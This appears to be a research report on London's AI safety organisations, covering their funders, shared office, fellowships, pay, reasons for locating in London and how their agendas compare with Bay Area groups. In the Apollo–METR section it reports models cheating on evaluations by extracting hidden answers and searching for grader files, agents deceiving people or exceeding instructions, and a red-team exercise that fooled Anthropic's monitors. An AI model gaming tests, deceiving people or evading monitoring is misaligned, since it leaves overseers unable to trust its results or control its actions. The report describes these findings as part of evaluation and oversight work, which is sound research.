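GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview as the organisation's main funders, but doesn't give the amount from each. Jaan Tallinn offered GovAI funding equal to about 6% of its 2025 spending, and most of the offer was conditional.

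London's AI safety organisations depend on big donors, but receive only a small share of what those donors give. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to the London Initiative for Safe AI was about 0.4% of what it gave to AI safety that year. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and GovAI together got just under 4% of Tallinn's 2025 funding round. Apollo, ControlAI and the London Initiative for Safe AI are not on the published list for that round.

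Tallinn takes advice from people outside his own staff. For the 2025 round, 12 evaluators estimated how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Software turned their estimates into possible grants, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator and made final adjustments. Under this process, an unusual project can win money even if only one evaluator is enthusiastic about it.

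The evaluators come from the same small field as the applicants. One of them, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also sits on GovAI's board. His group of six evaluators recommended no funding for GovAI, so there is no sign that he favoured it. Most of GovAI's award was based on an average of all the evaluators' estimates.

### New donors with ties to developers

Coefficient expected to give about $1 billion in 2026, a figure that seems to include biosecurity. Other donors are growing too. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, might give $250 million, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that also invested in Apollo, planned to give $100 million. If all the digest's forecasts came true, Coefficient's share would fall from 72% to about 56%.

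These numbers are rough. For example, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Longview will move $350 million to AI safety in 2026, based on doubling the increase Longview reported for the first half of the year. Longview's own target for all its work was about $200 million.

Evaluators can't safely accept some of the new money. A grant from the OpenAI Foundation would give Apollo a second financial tie to the company whose models it assesses, and would break at least the spirit of Apollo's rule against separate grants from organisations it tests.

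Apollo has received a grant through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. The grant paid for research on monitors that check an AI agent's behaviour for signs of scheming, without looking at its internal computations. This research is close to what Apollo now sells as Watcher. A pooled fund gives any one developer less influence than a direct grant would, but Apollo still gets money through its customers' trade association.

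### The shared office

Several London groups have worked in the shared office that the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* lists Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, among the first tenants. Independent researchers also rent desks or visit for talks, and past speakers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Apollo was still sharing LISA's office near Old Street in late 2025.

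A small group in a shared office gets a meeting room, regular talks and experienced neighbours without signing its own lease. Separate premises are expensive. GovAI spent $2.4 million, about a fifth of its 2025 budget, on facilities and equipment, including work on its new office in King's Cross.

Open Philanthropy has paid for much of LISA. Its first grant was $237,000. It then gave £563,600 (*London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support*) and, in March 2025, £1,268,000 (*London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*). A separate grant provided £640,000 over two years (*London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space*). If Open Philanthropy stopped funding LISA, several organisations could have to look for new offices at the same time, including some that it does not fund directly.

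Some of the people who run LISA also use it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs were on its first advisory board. Open Charities lists Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS research programme, as a current trustee. Tenants know best what a shared office needs, but they also have an interest in who gets the desks and what they cost.

LISA has also helped new groups get started. Catalyze Impact ran a London incubator in the winter of 2024–25 for 11 young organisations, both companies and nonprofits, and thanked LISA's staff for their help. Some of the 11 had found initial funding by the time Catalyze Impact introduced them.

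### Training programmes

Most of the programmes that train people for this work in London have used LISA's office. LISA's strategy document lists ARENA, MATS and LASR Labs among them. GovAI runs its own fellowships from King's Cross.

| Programme | What participants do | Latest known size | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Learn machine learning engineering in a bootcamp of four to five weeks | — | — |
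| BlueDot Impact | Take courses on AI safety | — | — |
| LASR Labs, run by Arcadia Impact | Do supervised research in London | — | — |
| MATS in London | Continue research they began with a mentor on the main MATS programme | — | $282,300 from Tallinn (2023) |
| GovAI fellowships | Do three months of supervised research on AI policy | 81 fellows (2025) | Part of GovAI's $11.9 million |

BlueDot runs courses and, in 2026, also began making grants to people. It planned to increase these grants from $400,000 to about $4 million. A student could therefore discover the field through a BlueDot course and then get their first research funding from BlueDot.

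GovAI's figures are the most detailed. It received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows, roughly one for every 220 applications. (The director's introduction to the same report gives 74 fellows, or one in 243.) Two of the three groups of fellows worked in London and the third in Washington. Applications nearly doubled from 2024, but the number of places grew faster, so the acceptance rate rose from about 0.37% to 0.45%. Some people may have applied more than once, so each person's odds were probably a little better.

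GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were studying, had temporary jobs or worked in other fields, including technical AI safety.

Outsiders can't easily check this result, since GovAI collected the information itself and decided which jobs counted. It also doesn't show how many alumni would have found such jobs anyway. Suppose GovAI followed 100 applicants who had only just missed a place, and 45 of them were working in AI governance a year later. The fellowship would then have raised the rate by about 15 percentage points, not 60. GovAI could make this comparison with fairly little work, because it turns away more than 99% of applications and already has the rejected applicants' names.

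Surveys of participants are even weaker evidence. Sixteen people completed GovAI's part-time Policy Program, and 90% of those who answered its survey would strongly recommend it. The sample is small, and a recommendation doesn't show that the course helped anyone get a job.

### Where people go

GovAI's former fellows and visiting researchers have gone on to work at AISI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Microsoft and the US Senate. GovAI also lends staff to DSIT while continuing to pay them, so some of them get to know a possible future employer before they leave GovAI.

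People also move between the London organisations. Former Conjecture staff helped start Apollo and ControlAI. GovAI's director of operations, Abraham Rowe, used to be chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, Apollo's former fiscal sponsor.

This movement of people spreads skills quickly but makes independence harder to judge. A fellow who studies how a developer should manage risk may hope to work there a year later. The benefit to London is also uncertain when a trainee leaves for a frontier developer. The trainee may improve the developer's safety work, but the programme has spent charitable money training an employee for a very rich company.

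Skills outside research are now a bottleneck too. In 2026 GovAI opened a track of its London fellowship to people with experience in operations, communications, fundraising and similar work, because demand for them was rising. Its annual report lists 11 new operations staff, including a general counsel.

### Advertised pay

| Role | Organisation | Pay | When advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and compliance manager | Apollo Research | £100,000–£150,000 | Late 2025 |
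| Chief executive | LISA | £95,000–£125,000, or more for an exceptional candidate | Early 2025 |
| Finance associate | Apollo Research | £220–£280 a day at first, then a salary equivalent to £40,000–£50,000 full-time | April 2026 |

The chief executive's range comes from a post by James Fox on the forum LessWrong, and the finance associate's comes from *Finance Associate*, an AI-written summary of Apollo's advertisement. The finance job starts part-time, but over 220 working days its daily rate would come to between £48,400 and £61,600. That is more than the later salary, though a contractor normally gets no paid holiday or employer's pension contribution.

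Apollo was willing to pay its first lawyer more than LISA expected to pay the person running the charity. Lawyers with the experience Apollo wanted can earn high salaries at commercial firms. Apollo was also about to raise money from investors, while LISA was a nonprofit that relied heavily on one donor. Both jobs paid far more than the junior finance role, so people working in AI safety in London can have very different standards of living, even within the same office.

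## Why founders chose London over the Bay Area

Most of the known grants to London's AI safety nonprofits come from American donors, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in the Bay Area. Founders who settled in London in 2022 and 2023 were therefore more than 5,000 miles from much of their funding and many of their peers, and few of them explained why they chose the city.

### What the founders said

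In its launch post, Conjecture said it was in London but gave no reason. In *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), posted the next day, the researcher Ethan Perez asked how the company differed from Redwood Research, which is in Berkeley. Connor Leahy listed several differences in research and legal form, then added that Conjecture was in London: "Not everyone lives out in the Bay". He did not claim that London was a better place for the work.

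Apollo Research described itself as "based in London" without saying why. ControlAI describes its campaigns and legal forms but doesn't explain its choice of city.

LISA, which runs the shared office, is the exception. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* gives these reasons:

- London is the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI developers have offices.
- Many researchers and software engineers want to work on AI safety but can't or won't move to the Bay Area, because of visas, partners, family or culture.
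- The British government takes the subject seriously, and policymakers and researchers work within 30 minutes of each other.
- Visitors from America and Europe can easily use London as a base.
- Training programmes can bring people to Britain more easily than to the United States.

LISA wrote this post after its office had opened, since it mentions the Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute, which both date from November 2023, two months after the opening. LISA was also trying to attract tenants and donors, so it had a reason to make London sound attractive. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs helped write the post. They presumably agreed with it by then, but that doesn't show what they were thinking when they started their own organisations.

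| Organisation | Reason given around the time | Where the founders already were | Later expansion or move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture (2022) | "Not everyone lives out in the Bay" | Unclear; many had worked together online | None known |
| Apollo Research (2023) | None | Hobbhahn was studying in Germany; three colleagues had worked at Conjecture | San Francisco office |
| LISA (2023) | Developers, talent, government, transport and immigration | Among groups already working in London | None known |
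| ControlAI (2023) | None known | Andrea Miotti had worked at Conjecture | American nonprofit |
| BlueDot Impact (moved to London in 2023) | None known | Cambridge | Headquarters moved to San Francisco in 2026 |

### Starting where people already are

Leahy's remark points to the simplest explanation, that people started organisations near where they or their colleagues already lived. BlueDot Impact, for example, began as reading groups at Cambridge University in 2021 and moved to London two years later, according to its *About us* page. One of its founders, Dewi Erwan, is originally from Wales, according to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*. He had been executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's podcast page *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). London was a short train journey from Cambridge and, unlike Berkeley,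 didn't require moving to a new country.

Apollo and ControlAI both drew on people who had worked at Conjecture. Because Conjecture had gathered its team in London, these people already had colleagues and probably homes there. The three organizations' locations are therefore not independent evidence of London's advantages. The explanation for all three depends largely on why Conjecture chose the city, and Leahy said very little about that.

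Where people already lived only partly explains why founders chose London. Hobbhahn was finishing his doctorate in Tübingen, so working in London meant moving. Some of Conjecture's staff could not move to London, and others wanted to spend months each year with their families abroad.

### Visas

Of the five organisations, only LISA named immigration as a reason. Britain and the United States each have a visa for people with outstanding records and another for employees with a job offer.

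| Route | Cost | Time | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Talent (Britain) | The applicant usually pays, including a health charge for the whole stay | Open all year; most applicants need an endorsement before the visa | No lottery; depends on the applicant's record |
| Skilled Worker (Britain) | The employer pays for sponsorship; the worker often pays the visa fee and health charge | Open all year, but a new employer must first get a licence | No lottery; good if the job meets the salary and skill rules |
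| H-1B (United States) | The employer pays most fees | Most employers must enter once a year | Most applicants depend on a lottery |
| O-1 (United States) | Filing fees, and often a large legal bill for preparing evidence | Open all year | No lottery, but the standard is "extraordinary ability" |

A visa lottery is especially bad for a start-up that needs particular people at the same time. If a team wanted three foreign researchers and each had a 50% chance, it would get all three only one time in eight. A London employer with a sponsor licence could reasonably expect to hire all three if the jobs met the visa rules. A founder with a Global Talent visa can also start a company without an employer's sponsorship.

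The American visa system is more open to some safety organisations than this comparison suggests. Nonprofit research organisations can be exempt from the annual H-1B limit, and so from the lottery. A Berkeley nonprofit doing work like Apollo's might have qualified, but a company like Conjecture would not. Senior researchers may also qualify for an O-1 visa. The visa argument for London is therefore strongest for companies and for people early in their careers, such as the trainees LISA had in mind.

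Visas also explain the choice of London over Berkeley better than the choice of London over Berlin. Since Brexit, German researchers have needed permission to work in Britain, but they can still work elsewhere in the EU without it. In September 2025 the American government imposed a very large fee on many new H-1B applications for people abroad, which strengthened the case for staying in Britain but came too late to influence where any of these organisations were founded.

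Starting in London can make it easier to move staff to the US later. When Apollo Research opened its San Francisco office, it told applicants it could sponsor visas and arrange internal transfers. The US visa for transfers within a company has no lottery, but it is limited to managers and people with specialised knowledge who have already worked for the company abroad.

### Hiring, pay and the government

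The known recruits to the early teams came mostly from EleutherAI and Conjecture rather than Google DeepMind, where a London founder might hope to hire. LISA reports that people have also moved the other way, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the government's testing body all hiring researchers from LISA's office. British universities better explain the location of some assurance firms, since Holistic AI, Mindgard and Safe Intelligence all grew out of them.

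London's lower salaries may have been a factor, but none of these founders gave them as a reason. Conjecture promised salaries "competitive with FAANG", a group of American technology companies that includes Google and Apple. Those companies generally pay less in London than in California, so Conjecture could have matched their London salaries and still saved money. Apollo Research started with lower pay but intended to raise salaries as it grew. Founders mainly seeking low costs would probably have found Berlin or Warsaw cheaper still.

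Being near the British government explains ControlAI's choice of London better than it explains any other organisation's. Miotti started ControlAI to influence a summit that Britain was about to host, so California would have been an odd base. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* also describes "sustained engagement" with lawmakers, which is easier from an office near Parliament. The same reasoning applies to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

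The chance to work with the British government on AI testing does less to explain why Conjecture and Apollo chose London. Conjecture started more than a year before Britain had an AI testing body. Apollo introduced itself shortly before the government's Frontier AI Taskforce began looking for outside partners. Working with the Taskforce later gave Apollo a good reason to stay, but Apollo could not have counted on that when it chose the city.

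### Does distance protect independent thought?

London could offer founders some distance from the Bay Area's small AI community. A researcher in Berkeley may share an office, a house or friends with people who work for frontier developers, and criticising a company is harder when it might upset a flatmate. Researchers in a small community can also come to share assumptions without noticing.

None of the five organisations seems to have given this as a reason at the time. Conjecture's founders did want to pursue their own ideas. Leahy told Perez that they couldn't walk into an existing group with a new way of thinking about language models and expect to get a team. This explains why they started a company, but they could have done that in Berkeley.

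Conjecture had other ties to the Bay Area. It planned to publish mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website that Bay Area researchers also used, and it took money from Silicon Valley investors. LISA worried about groupthink and wanted to support many kinds of research, yet it planned closer ties with Constellation, FAR AI and CHAI, all in Berkeley. Google DeepMind is in London, so researchers there, like those in the Bay Area, may have friends at a frontier developer.

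Apollo came closest to this argument when it said the field would benefit from several "somewhat uncorrelated" evaluation teams. If two teams make different mistakes, one may catch what the other misses. Working in different cities could make their mistakes less alike, but different methods and staff probably matter more.

### The case for the Bay Area

For an organisation that works with frontier developers, the best reason to be in the Bay Area is access to the people who make decisions. A London office of OpenAI or Anthropic is useful for recruitment and talks, but the researchers training a particular model may be in San Francisco. When they start work at 9am, it is usually 5pm in London. A London evaluator who finds something strange in the morning may wait all day for an explanation, and a developer can easily release a model before two or three of these exchanges are complete.

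Even Berkeley may be too far from the major AI developers in San Francisco. Mox, a shared office and events space in San Francisco, reports that METR, an AI evaluator, was considering an office very close to those developers. Mox saw its own location as a disadvantage because many of them were not within walking distance.

The Bay Area also has the largest community of people working on AI safety, so a founder in Berkeley can find a co-founder, an experienced adviser or someone to criticise an early idea without leaving the city. In its fundraising appeal, Mox says it signed up more than 40 members and hosted 20 events within six weeks of opening, and cites Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs in Berkeley as its models. By contrast, LISA said in its launch post that it was the only London office reserved for AI safety professionals.

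A broader argument for the Bay Area is that a safety organisation there can talk regularly to many of the people who will build advanced AI, and might change how they build it. Most of these people will never work for a safety organisation. London also has AI engineers, but fewer of them work on frontier models.

Investors are another attraction of the Bay Area. *The SF Bay Area Has Become The Undisputed Leader In AI Tech* cites data from Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups, showing that Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI in one year. A few very large investments in frontier developers probably account for much of this, so a small safety company would gain less than the figure suggests.

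Conjecture raised money from California without moving there. Leahy said its founders had wanted roughly $10 million or more and had found Silicon Valley investors much less demanding than the charitable funders of AI safety. Donors could also be flexible about location. Open Philanthropy, based in San Francisco, supported LISA through its field-building programme (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). These examples weaken the case for moving to raise money, but they don't show how many London founders failed to get a meeting because of where they were based.

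### Who moved, and in which direction

BlueDot Impact had all the advantages that LISA listed, but left LISA's offices after three years. Most of its staff were leaving to open an office in San Francisco, according to BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Leaving Party*. It still has staff in London and plans to grow from 20 people to 50 within a year.

BlueDot has not said publicly why it moved. It finds people who could work on AI safety and supports them until they have full-time jobs, so it may have wanted to be near more employers. Money may also have made a difference. In 2021, BlueDot was a small group in Cambridge that could hardly have afforded to move its staff to California. It raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, the year it announced the American expansion.

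The British government's own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), had also announced a San Francisco office by May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit. According to AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office*, it wanted to hire more people, work closely with its American counterpart and have more contact with other researchers. Since AISI is part of the British government, its decision suggests that proximity to that government does not remove the need for a Bay Area office.

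Fewer organisations have expanded from the Bay Area to London than in the other direction. OpenAI and Anthropic opened London offices, but they are AI developers, not independent safety groups. The closest example among safety groups is MATS, which is based in Berkeley but also runs its extension programme in London, partly because of the easier immigration rules that LISA mentioned.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had moved to London from the Bay Area. In 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would return to the Bay Area and start a nonprofit there to research alignment. He gave family as his reason for moving, so his return is weak evidence that the Bay Area offers founders professional advantages. He had mixed feelings about leaving and still thought highly of AISI.

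These moves suggest that London's appeal depends on the kind of work an organisation does. ControlAI needs to be near Parliament and has kept its British base while adding staff abroad. BlueDot, which can teach online from anywhere, moved its headquarters once it had more money. Apollo advises governments but relies on AI developers for access to models, and it now has offices in both London and the Bay Area.

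### The missing founders

A sample of only London founders can't show how their reasons differed from those of people who chose Berkeley. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR AI, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, both studied at Cambridge and later started their organisations in Berkeley. The sample would leave out both, even though they had good reasons to consider Britain.

Suppose 20 founders chose London and 16 of them had already lived in Europe. That seems to show that earlier residence matters. Now suppose another 30 founders chose Berkeley. The same London figures could fit either of these results:

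| | Berkeley founders who had lived in Europe | Share of founders from Europe who chose London | Share of other founders who chose London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence makes no difference | 24 of 30 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Residence makes a large difference | 3 of 30 | 16 of 19 (84%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

A better study would list everyone who founded an AI safety organisation in either place between, say, 2021 and 2025. It would record where each person lived a year before founding it, which countries they could work in without a visa, where their first money came from and whether their work required access to a government or a developer. It should also include people who planned an organisation but never started it, since a failed visa application could have stopped them. Grantmakers could find some of these people in their lists of rejected applicants.

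Researchers could also ask for emails and grant applications from the time, because founders may later remember better reasons than the ones they had. For visas, the H-1B lottery allows an unusually fair comparison because applicants who win and lose should be similar on average. If many more of the losers later worked in London, visas were probably the reason. But there may be too few AI safety founders among the applicants for a clear answer.

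## How the agendas differ from those of Bay Area organisations

If founders mostly started organisations where they or their colleagues already lived, London groups have no obvious reason to have different goals from Bay Area groups, though ControlAI's highly visible campaign can give the impression that they do. Comparing that campaign with a Berkeley research group would mostly show how campaigns differ from research groups, so this section pairs each London organisation with an American one that does similar work.

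### Apollo Research and METR

Apollo studies whether models are disposed to deceive people, while METR, in Berkeley, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete alone.

METR gives an AI agent more than a hundred software tasks and pays skilled people to do most of them to measure how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50%. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours by its standard method, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

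The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

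Since the tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, a long horizon doesn't show that a model could do a whole job, which usually involves other people and unclear goals. It also doesn't show whether a model would use its abilities against its developers. Apollo's tests address this, but a model that schemes in one of Apollo's scenarios might be too incompetent to do much damage elsewhere.

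In practice, neither group can study one question without the other. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
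|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Apollo has seen similar behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models searching for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

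The clearest difference is in the evidence each group trusts. Apollo became known for artificial scenarios, whereas METR gave such demonstrations little weight in its Frontier Risk Report, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR relied more on real incidents, models' cheating on METR's own tasks, and information about how the companies trained their models.

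METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

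METR has good reason to be wary of artificial scenarios, since models increasingly recognise them. But METR acknowledges that incidents reveal only the behaviour that somebody noticed. It found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse, and it said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less.

METR and Apollo increasingly want the same access. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR asked that independent investigators be allowed to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Apollo wants much the same, but its terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

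The London and Bay Area organisations also share ideas and a funding channel. The 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming, by Balesni and colleagues, had authors from Apollo, METR, AISI and Redwood Research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended money for both groups. METR, Apollo's nearest American counterpart, says its donors include AISI, which is part of the British government.

### ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

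The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley spent most of its history on the mathematics of aligning advanced AI. It then concluded that this research was unlikely to succeed in time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

ControlAI and MIRI both warn that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and both want an international halt, though neither demands a permanent one. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposed a 20-year halt. MIRI's draft agreement would last until AI development could proceed without the dangers it lists (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

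| | ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Ban superintelligence and its precursors | Halt the development of increasingly general AI |
| International plan | A coalition of countries that ban it at home and deter others | An international body that monitors AI and enforces limits |
| Audience | Legislators in several countries, and the public | Policymakers, and readers of its books and news |
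| Method | Briefings, draft bills and campaigns | Treaty design, policy memos and publishing |

MIRI wants to restrict more AI development than Miotti does. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti distinguishes a ban on superintelligence from "pacing" all AI, and says other development for defence and economic competitiveness should continue. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, MIRI's agreement would limit the size of AI training runs and restrict some kinds of research. A developer could break the limit by training a large model intended only for medicine.

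An inspector can check a limit on the size of training runs without understanding the model. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. In 30 days they can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, so nobody can have used them for a larger training run in that time. ControlAI's draft law depends more on judging a model's skills, such as hacking. These skills are more closely tied to the actual danger, but judgments about them are much easier to dispute.

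A fixed limit on training calculations becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train better models with fewer of them. That is a good reason to restrict research as well, but ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that verification would be difficult.

They also disagree about who would enforce a halt. Scher wants an international body that could enforce bans on large training runs. Miotti says his plan "does not mean a global regulator" and would rely on agreements between countries, deterrence and Western leverage over chips. This is a change of emphasis from *A Narrow Path*, which called for new international institutions. MIRI, by contrast, has been compiling Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance, and says it updated its memo on them in October 2026.

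ControlAI puts more effort than MIRI into getting individual politicians to take a public position. MIRI also talks to policymakers, but much of its recent output is for readers, including the news channel AI StopWatch and a giveaway of 1,000 copies of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two approaches could complement each other, because the Sobel bill would oblige ministers to seek a treaty and MIRI has drafted one.

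There is no known joint paper or shared employee. Too little is public about ControlAI's donors to say whether the two share funders.

### Conjecture and Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, sells interpretability tools and research. It tries to explain and change existing models, whereas Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation plan was to build systems designed from the start so that people could follow their reasoning.

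To fix the tumour classifier that relied on pen marks, an interpretability researcher would search the trained model for activity that represents ink, suppress it, and check whether the scores became more accurate. A developer following Conjecture's plan would divide the job among separate parts. One might list the unusual cells, another compare them with a written medical standard, and a third recommend a diagnosis. A doctor could then see that the comparison did not use ink, though the part that listed the cells might still be opaque.

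Goodfire can apply its approach to the models people already use, so its market is much larger than Conjecture's. But its explanations may leave out the part of a model that matters. For example, a researcher may find one shortcut the model relies on and miss a second. Conjecture's approach could avoid some of the work of interpreting a model, but only if systems built from understandable steps were good enough for people to choose them over ordinary models. Conjecture has published no experiment showing that they are.

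Conjecture and Goodfire both took venture capital and planned to pay for research through products. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who had gone from Conjecture to Apollo, later joined Goodfire, where they continued trying to split a network's parameters into separate parts, instead of splitting its activity into features. Some of the research that began at Conjecture therefore continued in San Francisco, while Conjecture moved to a different plan.

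Anthropic has invested in Goodfire but is not known to have invested in Conjecture. A minority stake does not make Goodfire part of a frontier developer, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if Goodfire had to publicly assess Claude.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Horizon Institute

The best American match for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which is in Washington rather than the Bay Area. It places people with technical knowledge in government, much as the Centre does through secondments. Longview's public fund has supported both.

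Horizon mainly supplies people, while the Centre also argues for particular policies, such as a national system for reporting AI incidents. A Horizon fellow in a senator's office might work on a bill that Horizon has never taken a position on. The Centre's recommendations are easier to judge because outsiders can check whether the government adopted them.

In 2023 critics in London and Washington criticised the influence of effective altruism on AI policy. An organisation that places people in government is open to this criticism even if it gives them no instructions, because it chooses who is placed.

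### Longview and Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, in San Francisco, relies mainly on one couple's fortune, whereas Longview has to persuade many separate donors.

Coefficient can commit more money to one group than Longview can. In October 2026 Coefficient gave Epoch AI $22.7 million for general support, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That grant was larger than the $20 million Longview's Frontier AI Fund had raised by September 2025. Longview has less money but more freedom to find donors who disagree with Coefficient.

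They each accept that many grants will fail. Although Longview is an alternative to Coefficient, grants from Coefficient have paid much of its running costs.

### Do London groups lean to policy?

ControlAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and GovAI work mainly on policy, while Apollo, Conjecture, Faculty and the assurance start-ups have mainly done technical work. In the Bay Area, Berkeley-based MIRI also focuses on policy, and its *Research* says that its current focus is on halting increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers.

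METR also does policy work. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on the same day as Hobbhahn, according to METR's *Updates*. Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff, was due to brief senators privately two weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

Comparing London with the Bay Area alone also understates American policy work, because Britain's government and AI researchers are in the same city, while the US government is in Washington. If, hypothetically, four of ten London groups and one of ten Bay Area groups worked on policy, the London groups would seem much more focused on it. Adding six policy groups in Washington would bring the American total to seven of 16, or 44%, slightly more than London's 40%.

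Some of London's policy work concerns the United States. In December 2025 Apollo Research (2025) analysed seven AI security provisions in an American defence bill. It has since focused particularly on how the American government buys and uses AI.

### Do they oppose frontier developers more readily?

The best evidence that the agendas differ comes from 2023. In September, METR, a Berkeley group that had helped create the idea of responsible scaling policies, described them and explained why it found them promising. ControlAI, a London group, formed the next month to oppose them.

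MIRI, in the Bay Area, opposes AI developers' whole aim at least as strongly as ControlAI does in London, while Apollo and Faculty, also in London, sell services to developers. London's opposition comes largely from one circle, so it is better evidence of that circle's views than of the city's. Conjecture staff started ControlAI, and Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's Refine programme, is now a policy researcher at ControlAI.

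A group's need for access to developers explains more about its agenda than its location does. ControlAI and MIRI can do their main work without any developer's cooperation. Apollo and METR both need that cooperation, although Apollo charges AI companies and METR refuses their money. METR does use large amounts of free computing from developers, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information.

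An organisation can work with a developer and still criticise it. In 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. METR published this result, but noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Apollo was similarly willing to embarrass a partner when it complained publicly about its access to OpenAI.

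### Are they less tied to one school of thought?

Many of the older groups in London and the Bay Area come from the same community around effective altruism and the forum LessWrong, where people have long discussed the dangers of superintelligence. Conjecture published much of its early work on LessWrong, and Apollo Research still posted its May 2026 update there as well as on its own site.

London organisations do not always depend less on this circle of funders than Bay Area ones do. METR, in the Bay Area, is supported by the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, as well as Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In London, Apollo's known grants came mostly from Open Philanthropy, though investors have since broadened its funding.

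Funding is only indirect evidence of what people think. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy before joining METR. The organisations' plans suggest that views within Berkeley vary widely. MIRI wants to halt the development of more general AI, while METR tries to measure the danger and check developers' safeguards.

The London organisations most clearly outside the LessWrong community are commercial firms such as Mindgard, Holistic AI and Faculty, which could find customers without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Comparing only Apollo, Conjecture and ControlAI with Berkeley organisations would leave these firms out, but the Bay Area also has security companies with no connection to LessWrong.

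A survey could show better than funding records or founders' histories whether London is less tied to one school of thought than the Bay Area. Researchers could ask technical staff in both places how likely they think ordinary training is to produce a scheming model, and what would change their minds. If opinions varied more in London than in the Bay Area among people doing the same kind of work, that would be some evidence that London is less tied to one school.
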